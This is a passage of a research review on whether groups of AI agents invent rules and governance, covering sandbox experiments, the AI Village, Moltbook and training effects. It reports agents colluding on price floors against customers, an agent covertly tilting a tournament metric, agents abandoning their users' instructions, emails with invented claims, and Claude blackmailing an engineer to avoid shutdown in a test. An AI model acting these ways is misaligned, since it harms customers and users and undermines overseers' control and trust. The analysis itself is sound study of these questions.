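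This may not have been teamwork, because the agents may not have known that they had partners. When Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store, the paired agents on Astra still saved their results in all 50 runs, so they were probably keeping notes for themselves. In the main experiment, none of the 100 paired Astra agents that read another's entry mentioned anyone else in its recorded reasoning. Agents on other models saved less. In the pairs on Claude Sonnet 5, at least one agent wrote to the store in only 9 of 50 runs, so most agents had no entry from a partner to read.

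Agents can therefore coordinate without proposing or agreeing to anything, and perhaps without being aware that they are a group, so smooth cooperation is not evidence that they have made rules. Whether the agents in this experiment appeared to cooperate depended on an ordinary sentence, "Check your workspace again," which doesn't mention other agents.

### Price floors and truces

The agents in these two studies had no conflicting interests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups whose members had them, and these groups did make rules for themselves.

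In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and everyone charges 15. If one seller drops to 14, it takes the others' customers, they cut their prices too, and the price falls towards 10, where nobody makes a profit. The sellers can avoid this by agreeing on a minimum price, much as fishers can protect a lake by agreeing on a maximum catch.

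When the selling agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents watched a public list of prices and matched each other's prices to the penny. Both arrangements kept them from competing on price, but the channel let them put the arrangement into words. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the agreed floor was a norm and the silent matching was a shared habit.

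Nobody had suggested a rule, but the agents' goal of making money gave them reason enough to set one. The price floor worked against customers, who had no say in it. An agreement like this is evidence that the agents understood the game, not that they were civic-minded.

The truces came from a conflict the researchers built into the instructions. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon began undoing each other's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time, and recorded how each conflict ended, counting it as a truce if all three agents agreed to a resolution.

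Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the conflict was never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents explained their conflicting instructions, apologised and asked a human to step in. In some Mythos runs, the conflict first ended by force, but the agents later reversed this and made peace. Every agent could leave messages for the others, so the ability to communicate did not produce an agreement by itself.

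Agents running Sonnet 4.6, the version of Claude from Emergence World, usually failed to agree on anything here, where they had a serious dispute but no town hall and no instructions to take part. The tasks differ in many other ways, and this one was a contest over a program rather than life in a town. Even so, how many laws a model produces seems to be a poor guide to whether it can make a rule when it needs one.

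### The tournament

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents called a truce and also agreed on how to settle the dispute. They would measure how well the program performed in each language and keep the best version. In the run that Anthropic describes, the agent working in the Rust language won, and the other two gave up control of the program.

The agents in the tournament first agreed on what to measure, then ran the test and accepted the result. Nobody enforced the decision; it was binding because the losers gave way. Agreeing on the criterion in advance matters because a losing agent has already accepted the grounds on which it lost. The tournament is a small example of what McGinnis calls constitutional choice, made without a voting tool or a town hall.

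Once the agents had agreed to let a measurement decide, competition shifted to the choice of measurement, and the Rust agent tried to tilt that choice towards Rust. In its private reasoning, it expected Rust to win a performance test and looked for criteria that the others would accept as neutral. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The proposal did end the conflict, so it could be both useful to the group and biased towards its author.

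It also bound users who had never agreed to it, because each agent was working under a user's instructions and the two agents that lost abandoned their instructions. Asking a human which language to use would have taken longer but left the decision with someone entitled to make it.

This is stronger evidence of agents inventing governance than the laws in Emergence World, because no one had given these agents a procedure or told them to make one. The evidence is still limited, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had a tournament, and the agents in each group were copies of one model, which tend to make the same choices and may find it easier to agree. Programmers also commonly use performance tests to compare two versions of a program, so the idea was already familiar.

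But agents don't always make a rule when they need one. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded the system with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117. Anthropic suggests that a forum for agreeing on shared practices might help, depending on the model and its instructions.

### More than a year in the AI Village

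These experiments last hours at most. The AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, follows agents running on different models over many months. It began with four agents and had grown to 27 by the time an outside observer, Kozobarich, reported on it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each agent has its own computer and writes its own memory, and the agents talk in a group chat.

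The organisers of the AI Village usually set a new goal every week and typically send one to four more messages during the week. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* says the prompt contains a description of the agent's situation and tools, its memory, recent events and the current goal. Binksmith's description includes no constitution or voting tool.

The agents have introduced many roles and procedures, and in most cases it is clear what prompted them:

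| Period | What the agents introduced | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Coordination documents | A goal to choose a charity together and raise money |
| June 2025 | Rotating leadership | A holiday with no set goal, while viewers could write in the chat |
| September–October 2025 | A "Mutual-Aid Playbook" | A goal to help each other with recurring problems |
| December 2025 | A "Memory Management Protocol" | A free choice of goals |
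| January 2026 | A voting method, a runoff and a ruling on the leader's term | A goal to elect a leader |
| 2026 | Checks to show donors that a fundraiser was genuine | The agents' worry that people wouldn't trust them |

The rotating leadership looks the most spontaneous because the agents were free to do as they liked, but a viewer may have influenced it. Viewers could write to the agents, and one was promoting what AI Digest calls "an esoteric productivity framework" that same week. The published summary has only half a sentence on the leadership, with no information about who proposed it. A language model wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

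Between May and December 2025, the agents had at least seven periods in which they could choose what to do. Only the June summary mentions leadership. In the other periods, they wrote science fiction, played games, made generative art and planned an environmental data project, among other things. The December protocol, described in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), dealt with a limit of the system, which requires agents to keep condensing their own memories. The summaries are short and leave a lot out, but they don't suggest that these agents turn to governance whenever they have free time.

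The election is the most complete example of a procedure. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes how the organisers told the agents to hold a vote and let them choose the method. GPT-5 planned an online ballot, but it never appeared, so the agents voted in the chat, where each could approve several candidates. Three candidates tied with nine approvals each, so the agents held a runoff, which DeepSeek-V3.2 won by seven votes to one.

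The next day, the prompt still told the agents to elect a leader. GPT-5.1 ruled that the leader's term lasted a week, so they didn't need another election, though they held one anyway on the fifth day. The agents were instructed to have a leader, but the tie and the outdated prompt were accidents, and the agents came up with the runoff and the ruling themselves to deal with them.

Agents don't always use the procedures available to them. In 2026, the organisers asked a group of agents to train a model as their leader and then follow it. GPT-5.5 defined the leader as little more than a tool for handing out work, according to *AIs finetune their own leader a barking simpleton*. The leader issued orders for 20 hours over five days, and AI Digest counted seven rounds of testing on one of those days. The agents could vote the leader out at any time but never did, and they praised it to the end.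 Their standing instruction not to pause may have given them little opportunity to reconsider.

Agents also failed to make some rules they needed. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote their projects, and that most of the emails contained invented claims. The agents' playbooks helped them get more done, but the rule protecting outsiders came from the organisers, who told agents not to send unsolicited messages. Agents now need human approval before contacting strangers.

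Tekofsky describes the Village as evidence of what can happen, not of how often it happens. The Village runs only one copy of each model, with one long memory, so an agent's tendency to favor protocols could come from the model or from something the agent wrote down months earlier.

### Rules for a job and constitutions

The tournament, the runoff and the request to hold queries each dealt with an obstacle that had already appeared, and each ended once the agents had got past it. A constitution has to cover future disputes and establish who will decide them. Agents writing one have no natural place to stop, because they can always think of another case.

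Kozobarich describes an experiment in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide them in making policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating their process than making policy. The constitution was part of the assignment, just as a constitution was part of the town in Emergence World. None of the accounts of groups given ordinary work mentions a constitution, although the researchers weren't counting constitutions.

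The AI Village shows that agents can also write too many procedures when doing ordinary work. Its first fundraisers tended to write coordination documents instead of raising money. A later group put more effort into proving that its campaign was trustworthy than into reaching donors, partly because it faced restrictions on contacting people. Practical need can explain why these agents wrote a plan, but not why they kept adding to it. The additions look more like GPT-5.2's habit of turning any subject into a framework. Writing another protocol is easy for a language model and looks like progress when a goal has no clear end. Argon's agents, by contrast, had a limited number of test points and a puzzle to finish.

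## Agents on real forums: Moltbook and the Agent Village

Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Thousands of people connect their own agents to it, and each owner decides what their agent should be like. In all of the earlier experiments, by contrast, the experimenters chose the models, wrote the prompts and could look them up afterwards. Within a week of Moltbook's opening, agents there had proclaimed a king, opened a church and posted manifestos against humanity, and screenshots had spread around the world. These are probably the best-known examples of agents talking about power, but it is unusually hard to tell whether the ideas came from the agents or their owners.

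### How an agent comes to post

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) describes Moltbook as "a deliberate clone of Reddit's interface and affordances". Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. People may read the site, but only agents are supposed to write on it. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that their owners install on their own computers.

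Two sets of instructions shape what an agent writes. The owner's are in SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's tone, interests and boundaries. Moltbook adds its own, which *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) traced through archived copies. These instructions add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals, about every four hours at first and every 30 minutes from February 5. Each time it wakes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The timer, rather than an idea the agent had between visits, starts this process, and the model then has to find something to write.

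Moltbook's files also contain encouragement ("communities need participation to thrive") and ideas for posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) quotes one of these ideas, "start a discussion about AI/agent life", and finds that only 2.5% of posts matched any of them.

Besides setting an agent's personality, owners can order a post on a particular subject or use the agent's access key to post their own words. In Moltbook's first days, anyone could post as any agent because the site had left its database unsecured. The security researchers who found the database also learned that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents.

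The level of prompting therefore varies from agent to agent. An agent whose owner told it to found a religion is at the instructed level. An agent with a bland SOUL.md still gets a social theme from the forum itself, which is a society of agents with communities and votes. Forum readers see only the posts, so they can't tell the two apart.

### How much of the talk is about governance

Estimates of how often Moltbook's agents discuss governance run from 0.3% to 15%, mostly because researchers sorted the posts in different ways.

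| Study | What they sorted | Closest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts up to January 31 | Politics | 1.4% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments up to March 9 | Politics | 0.3% |
| Dube and colleagues | 272,620 posts up to February 18 | Governance & Moderation | 11.0% |
| Dube and colleagues | 1.07 million comments up to February 18 | Governance & Moderation | 15.0% |
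| Li and colleagues | 106,136 posts up to February 4 | None | – |

The lowest figures depend on how *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines politics. Its politics category covers "governments, regulations, policies, or figures", and the sample post praises the German politician Olaf Scholz by comparing him to a racing driver. That post is political, but it isn't governance talk because it isn't about how a group should make decisions. Abstract posts about "power structures" went into a separate category called Viewpoint, which also covered philosophy and aesthetics and held 20% of posts. An agent's essay on how agents should rule themselves could have been counted in either category.

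Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*. They grouped topics into seven broad domains adapted from a scheme for classifying news, and left out spam and empty pleasantries, which raises every domain's share. They also recorded who or what each topic was about, and 82.5% of the governance material concerned outside subjects rather than an agent or person.

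Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how many governance posts had agents discussing themselves. Agents discussed themselves in 21.3% of all posts, and nearly all of those posts were in the six other domains. That leaves about 400 of the 30,080 governance posts, or a little over 1%. A proposal to limit spam might count as an outside subject, so the estimate may miss posts in which agents make rules for their own forum. Still, it suggests that few governance posts are about how agents themselves should live.

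None of the six themes in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is governance. The researchers used a computer to sort post titles into 150 clusters, then grouped the clusters by hand into themes. The largest theme, at 31%, was consciousness and identity. "Community Engagement Social Protocols", at 16%, consists mainly of greetings and introductions, though its name suggests governance.

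The trend in the share over time is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues found that the first posts were all social, and that greetings and small talk fell from 62% of posts on January 28 to 32% on January 31. By then economics, promotion and politics together made up 21%. But the number of posts rose from 39 to 37,420 between those two days, so the shift could just as easily come from many new agents with different owners joining as from agents growing more political.

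Zerhoudi and colleagues later used the same categories as Jiang and colleagues and found a smaller share for politics, 0.3% compared with 1.4%. The difference may be due to method, because Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled posts differently and most of their items were comments. The two methods also gave very different safety ratings. Jiang and colleagues rated 40% of political posts as safe, while Zerhoudi and colleagues rated 0.2% of political items that way.

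Automated posting distorts these percentages further. An agent called Hackerclaw posted 4,535 near-copies of slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans", which is seven times the number of posts about politics that Jiang and colleagues found across all agents.

### Kings, churches and manifestos

A few posts about power received very large numbers of upvotes, but the totals are poor evidence that agents liked the idea of a king. When Jiang and colleagues collected their data, "A Message from Shellraiser", which presents taking part in the forum as loyalty to a leader, had 316,857 upvotes, and "The Coronation of KingMolt" had 164,302. Only 12,684 agents had ever posted or started a community by then. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data cover the same days and five more weeks, found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook may have removed most of the early votes.

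Posts by several of these rulers also promote cryptocurrencies called $SHELLRAISER and $KINGMOLT, and a manifesto titled "We Did Not Come Here to Obey" advertises another called $SHIPYARD. The Church of MEOWL promised that "holders shall be spared" when Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, rises. Owners who held these tokens had a financial reason to have their agents promote them.

The best-known religion, Crustafarianism, began on January 29 with a post announcing that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain". The post is governance talk because it creates offices and invites others to fill them. KingMolt also claims an office in its posts. But none of these posts sets out a way for a group to make decisions, and the studies don't describe Moltbook's agents adopting a constitution.

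A less famous post looks more like a response to a problem. After a fault in Moltbook's database made agents' names appear as "[deleted]", an agent published "The Isnad Declaration", which Li, Ma and colleagues quote. The declaration proposed that agents use cryptography to prove who they are instead of relying on the platform. The request to hold queries on Eichhorn and colleagues' message board also followed from a problem.

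### Telling owners from agents

To find out which posts came from people, Li used the heartbeat. An agent that posts only when its timer wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who steps in will disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same four-hour average but a coefficient of about 1.4. Li called accounts below 0.5 autonomous and accounts above 1 human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of all accounts had too few posts to classify.

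Li then looked for the first post on each of six subjects that had made headlines. None came from an account in the autonomous group. Posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion first came from irregular accounts. The first manifesto against humanity came from an account between the irregular and autonomous groups, but such posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. Li traced the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's own instructions and left claims about secret languages undecided.

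The timing test probably labels too many agents as human-influenced. The checklist lets an agent decide whether to post, and skipped turns make the gaps uneven. If an agent posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of the other times, then:

coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts on half of its visits scores 0.71, and one that posts on a tenth of them scores 0.95. Only agents that post on more than three quarters of their visits score below 0.5, so the test mainly identifies autonomous agents that post on almost every visit. Moltbook also shortened the interval between visits in the middle of Li's study. An agent with ten gaps of four hours and then forty of half an hour would score about 1.2 even if its owner never intervened.

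Zerhoudi and colleagues found more direct evidence that agents can act at uneven intervals without a person prompting them. Among the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, 99 acted at irregular intervals, many with typical gaps of less than a minute. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, half of them within about a hundredth of a second of the previous one. A program was plainly producing those actions, though it may have been a script with no language model choosing what to do.

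Li mainly checks the method by looking at which accounts returned after Moltbook's shutdown. In the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular. Li takes this as a sign that hands-on owners returned first, but also reports that autonomous accounts rose to 47.9% over the next few days because they resumed "before human operators re-engaged". These explanations contradict each other, and every agent needed its owner to reconnect it anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, Li reported that irregular accounts used more promotional language and more often had owners with no Twitter followers. In the revised version, with more data and a stricter method, Li found no clear link between timing and either content or ownership.

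Even a perfect timing test would show only who triggered a post. An owner can write "you are the prophet of a new church" in SOUL.md and leave the agent alone, and it will preach at regular intervals. Another owner can type "post something now" and let the model pick the subject. When Anthropic had copies of Claude talk to each other, the conversations turned to consciousness without anyone steering them, so a model could easily have started that subject on Moltbook. Li's evidence is a good reason not to treat the church as the agents' own idea, but it doesn't show that a person wrote the post.

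### Four accounts and fading influence

Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected up to February 5. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator. Nearly all of this activity happened on one day, and their share then fell to 0.5%. This is a reason to count agents or separate discussions rather than messages. The episode has no particular connection to governance, since the accounts commented on whatever was new.

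Li also found that human influence fades as agents reply to each other, with a half-life of 0.58 replies in discussions that human-influenced accounts started and 0.72 in those that autonomous accounts started. These half-lives describe the length of the messages, so they don't show that a human's idea fades that fast, or that later governance talk in the same discussion comes mostly from the agents. In the first group, posts averaged 119 words, direct replies 65 and replies to those 16. In the second, the averages were 67, 68 and 38. Agents' replies got shorter, as replies do on most forums, but a 16-word reply can still be about a human's idea, such as a king that an agent's owner invented.

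### A forum without much conversation

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook over 40 days and concluded that the site copies the form of social media without its function. Of the discussions with any comments, 86% contained only direct replies to the post, and in 91% the post's author never returned. Only 3.3% of the links between agents and those who commented on their posts went both ways, compared with 22–60% on the human platforms the researchers cite. A program trained to recognise arguments found no argumentative connection in 65% of the pairs it checked. Communities also strayed from their subjects. For example, the posts in the chess community were about other topics.

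This matters for governance because a rule has no effect unless a group knows about it. In Emergence World, a proposal needed votes from seven of the ten agents. On Moltbook, an agent can announce a republic, receive a few unrelated comments within a minute and never look at the page again. The announcement is still governance talk, but it is more like an essay than an attempt to govern.

Two papers give a less bleak picture. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) points out that many posts are short commands for creating units of a cryptocurrency, which nobody would expect to start a conversation. Excluding those posts makes the shallow discussions and low reciprocity in earlier studies much less extreme. The same objection probably applies to Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found that such commands made up 64% of posts in the largest community, which held 63% of all posts. But the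 objection doesn't explain why agents so rarely return to their own posts after others comment on them.

The other paper, *MoltNet* (2026), disputes the claim that agents never enforce norms. It reports that most submolts have recurring kinds of posts, and that agents complained when the cryptocurrency commands appeared. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement, but they looked mainly at downvotes, which agents almost never use. Jiang and colleagues do describe one post that drew 100 downvotes for daring agents to run a command on their owners' computers.

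Complaints about spam are the most believable governance talk on Moltbook, because agents had a practical reason to object and didn't have to play a king or a prophet to do so. The complaints express a norm at most, since the agents making them couldn't penalize spammers. Moltbook itself set the posting limits that worked.

### The Agent Village and its constitution

The Agent Village, which is separate from AI Digest's AI Village, put agents in a community of people who knew each other. It took place in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Healdsburg, California. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organisers' own report, 239 agents worked for individual residents. The agents answered questions about the calendar, booked events and negotiated with each other over which residents should meet.

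The village's organisers intended agents to take an interest in governing. Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) announced an experiment in whether personal agents could help a community "deliberate, coordinate, and govern better". The organisers planned to give the agents information about the village's "governance systems" and a shared digital plaza, and predicted that norms among agents would form within the first week. The design, including the harness, changed before June, so an agent in the village may not have received all of this.

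A resident named Oshyan then built Agent Commons, a public forum in the style of Moltbook. Agents introduced themselves there, replied to each other and worked on what Cosmos Institute calls a "living constitution". By the end they had written 469 posts, an average of about two per agent in the village.

Cosmos Institute doesn't say who proposed the constitution, what it contained, how many of the 469 posts were about it, or what instructions the forum gave to agents. Without those details, we can't tell what the case is evidence of. If Oshyan set up a page titled "Constitution" and invited agents to edit it, they had governance machinery, much like the agents in Emergence World. If a resident asked their agent to suggest a constitution, that agent was at the instructed level and the others were responding to it. If an agent suggested one on a forum whose instructions never mentioned rules,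 this would be one of the better examples of agents raising governance themselves, though the village's theme would still be a hint.

People elsewhere in the village also used the word "constitution". Simocracy, a system led by the company Protocol Labs, let residents create personas called Sims, each with its own constitution, values and speaking style. A Sim's constitution described what that Sim cared about, not how a group made decisions. Residents created 82 Sims, which judged 35 proposals for spending $10,000 from a community fund in ten rounds of $1,000. In each round, every participating Sim estimated how much additional good each proposal would do at different levels of funding. A Sim might value the first $100 of filament for a 3D printer highly and the next $100 much less. A program then combined all the estimates into one allocation. The money went to the filament, a sauna and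 a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets, among other things.

This is the clearest case in the village of agents making collective decisions with consequences, and it belongs entirely to the instructed level. People designed the procedure, and the Sims supplied judgments. The residents did not confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. One owner said that their Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have", while another corrected a vote.

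The village's agents also shared a limited resource, much like the lake in GovSim. They ran on a common supply of credits, and together they used it up. They could have proposed a limit on their forum, where they were apparently already writing a constitution, but Cosmos Institute doesn't mention any agent doing so. The agents may not have known how many credits were left, but the group needed a rule for the credits in a way it didn't need a constitution. About twenty residents, on the other hand, wrote policies that nobody had asked for on how their agents should negotiate.

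### A constitution that anyone can read

Another agent forum, 1F916 (named after the Unicode number of the robot-face emoji), publishes its constitution and the code that enforces it. The constitution has seven points, including rules that open the forum to any agent on any model, make a secret key the only form of identity, and forbid agents to vote for themselves. Another point limits each agent to one post, 20 comments and 50 votes a day, because "Agents have infinite throughput; a society requires choice." The constitution also makes the forum's income and costs public, to see whether agents can pay for their own hosting.

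Unlike "The Isnad Declaration" or KingMolt's decrees, most of these are working rules. For example, software blocks an agent that tries to post twice in a day. Agents and people can propose amendments and argue for them, but the text doesn't set up a vote. The maintainer decides which changes to adopt and gives reasons. The maintainer is an agent running on Claude, and a human "landlord" holds the passwords and a veto.

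The project's description doesn't say who drafted the constitution. Claude, as maintainer, writes the changes to the code, but that doesn't establish that it wrote the constitution too. The change history may show which account added each line, but not who came up with the text, since an agent may have added its owner's words or an owner may have adopted an agent's suggestion. Who wrote it hardly matters for agents that joined later, because their comments on the rules would be responses to governance machinery that was already in place.

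### Private instructions and public posts

Live forums can show how common governance talk is when no researcher has designed a town to study it. On Moltbook, agents could start communities, vote and post on almost any subject, and the largest topics were greetings, identity, technology and money. This is evidence against the idea that agents generally start discussing governance once there are enough of them. Problems the agents had, such as spam and disappearing names, seem to have prompted some of the more convincing governance proposals.

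Moltbook's changes to its instructions come closest to an experiment. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six of them:

- When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4.
- After it added a ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community, such posts there fell by 83%, though they dropped by only about 5 percentage points as a share of the community's posts because other posts declined too.
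- After it redesigned the checklist and told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", the number of posts fell by 48%.

These comparisons have no control group, and the last covers only four days after the change. Still, the effects are large, and they fit Dube and colleagues' argument that an agent's output depends mainly on the text it receives. They reached that view by inspecting OpenClaw's code, which shows what text the model receives but not how its posts would differ if that text changed.

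Some of the agents' habits persisted through all six changes to Moltbook's instructions, including their flattering tone and the similar ways they described themselves. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the models, but the habits could also come from standard wording in owners' files, which the changes didn't touch. Nobody has reported whether posts about governance became more or less common as the instructions changed, though the posts and the dates of the changes are public.

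Even with such a count, researchers could not compare models as Akkil and colleagues did. Only 1.5% of Moltbook's agents name a model in their profiles, and 89% of those name Claude, but agents that use Claude may be more likely to name their model. Agents also read each other's posts, so one owner's joke about a king can lead to hundreds of posts from agents whose owners never mentioned politics. To trace those posts to their source, researchers would need the owners' SOUL.md files and private messages to their agents.

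## What training contributes, and whether it amounts to a disposition

The model draws on its training to fill in whatever a sandbox's prompt leaves open, such as what a Moltbook agent should post about when its owner hasn't said. Knowing how a prompt brings out one learned pattern rather than another helps us judge what training contributes.

### How a prompt suggests a genre

To predict text well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. "The settlers gathered at the well" could come from a novel, a history textbook or a board game manual, and each would continue differently.

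Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat this as statistical inference about a hidden "concept" that runs through the whole document. The model doesn't have to settle on one concept. Its prediction averages over all of them, weighting each by how likely it is given the text so far. If the concepts are genres and the prediction is about whether the next message raises rules, this becomes:

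P(rules | context) = sum over genres g of P(g | context) × P(rules | g)

The first factor is the probability that the text belongs to a genre, and the second is how often rules come up in that genre.

Suppose there are only two genres, with invented numbers. Messages raise rules 30% of the time in text about founding a community and 2% of the time in all other text. A prompt about a new town makes the founding genre 50% likely, while a prompt about a coding project makes it 2% likely:

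Town: 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.16, or 16%

Coding project: 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

The same model raises rules about six times as often in the town, with no change in its training. A change in training could act on either genre, and the two cases look different from outside:

| | Town | Coding project |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 16% | 2.6% |
| Rules in founding text rise from 30% to 60% | 31% | 3.2% |
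| Rules in other text rise from 2% to 10% | 20% | 10.4% |

A model that has learned a stronger link between new communities and rules stands out mainly in towns, while one with a general habit of writing rules stands out mainly in plain settings, where its rate quadruples. GPT-5.2, which wrote procedures in an empty chat, fits the second pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks more like the first, although it passed so many laws in a town where it had also been instructed to take part.

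The formula also shows how one agent's stray remark can shift the whole group, since each agent reads the others' messages. In the coding project, a message about rules is 15 times as likely under the founding genre as under the other. Once such a message appears, the probability of the founding genre rises from 2% to 23%, and the chance that the next message is also about rules increases from 2.6% to 8.6%. If that message is about rules too, the chance for the one after it is 25%, close to the 30% of pure founding text.

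This formula is simplified. In Xie and colleagues' version, the second factor also depends on the prompt, so a council could become more likely when the well is running dry. The shorter form, which *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) also uses, assumes that the genre captures everything relevant. Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial documents with a simple statistical structure and tested it on a small synthetic dataset. Developers also train assistants well beyond prediction, so we shouldn't expect the formula to give exact rates for a real agent.

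### The texts behind the tendency

Several kinds of training text could teach a model to bring up rules. In stories about settlements, new groups form councils, and in forum moderation, bad posts lead to new rules. Political theory supplies vocabulary for discussing governance. Science fiction about AI societies depicts groups of AIs with their own laws.

Researchers could test one of these sources by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes it, then putting both in the same sandbox. No published experiment seems to have done this for settlement stories, moderation or political theory. Researchers have varied the text about AI in training data, but they did not measure governance talk.

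It is easier to see which genres a model defaults to. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 openly available models short, neutral openings such as "Actually," and let them continue. They left out the chat formatting that normally marks a user's message and the assistant's reply. The 256,000 texts covered a wide range of subjects, but the most common subjects differed between model families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27% of the time and mathematics 25% of the time. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9%. DeepSeek wrote about religion more than the others, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions, perhaps because its training included many exams.

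Kwon and Zou don't describe a preference for governance in any model family, and law made up less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's output. This counts against a strong default tendency to write about governance, but the models were writing alone. Their defaults also change easily. When Kwon and Zou restored the chat formatting, the models often asked what the user wanted to discuss. Sandboxes generally run models in their assistant form, so an agent's behaviour there reflects post-training as well as pretraining data.

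*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that training text shapes behaviour. The researchers trained four versions of a small model from scratch, varying only how much of the training text discussed AI and how it portrayed AI. For one version, they removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents about AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AIs in these documents behaved badly in one version and well in the other. After training, the researchers described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. The table shows how often the models chose the bad one.

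| Text about AI in training | Questions the added documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AIs changed how the models acted as AIs, and examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect than examples of bad behaviour. After post-training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one, so it can be hard to predict how a text will affect a finished assistant.

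Stories in which AIs form a society and write a charter could influence agents in the same way. Tice and colleagues' experiment can't show whether they do, because the models chose between two given options, one question at a time. They had no group to organise and never had to come up with the subject themselves.

Anthropic's researchers found signs of the same mechanism in a much more capable model. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), they investigate why Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They attribute this to the model treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falling back on how AIs behave in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour,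 even though the stories were not about blackmail.

The effect of the name matters in simulated towns because developers give agents names such as Flora and Kade. A model playing Kade may draw less on what post-training taught it about Claude and more on what characters in towns tend to do. Emergence World told its agents which model they ran on, and this may have weakened the effect.

### What post-training adds

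Developers also write down how they want their models to behave and use the text in training. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it "plays a crucial role in our training process".

Kutasov and colleagues had language models write documents about the constitution in the style of pretraining text, and trained a model on these before teaching it to chat. A large set of such documents, combined with stories about good AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents persisted after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Anthropic has used these methods for every Claude model released since Opus 4.5.

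That includes Sonnet 4.6, whose agents added the most articles to the constitution in Emergence World. A model trained on a lot of text about an AI's constitution might be quicker to write one, but there is little evidence for this. Claude's constitution describes the character of an assistant, not a procedure for a group. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic presumably trained in a similar way, posted nothing on Eichhorn and colleagues' message board. Nobody has reported training a model with and without the constitution documents and comparing how many rules each version proposes to a group.

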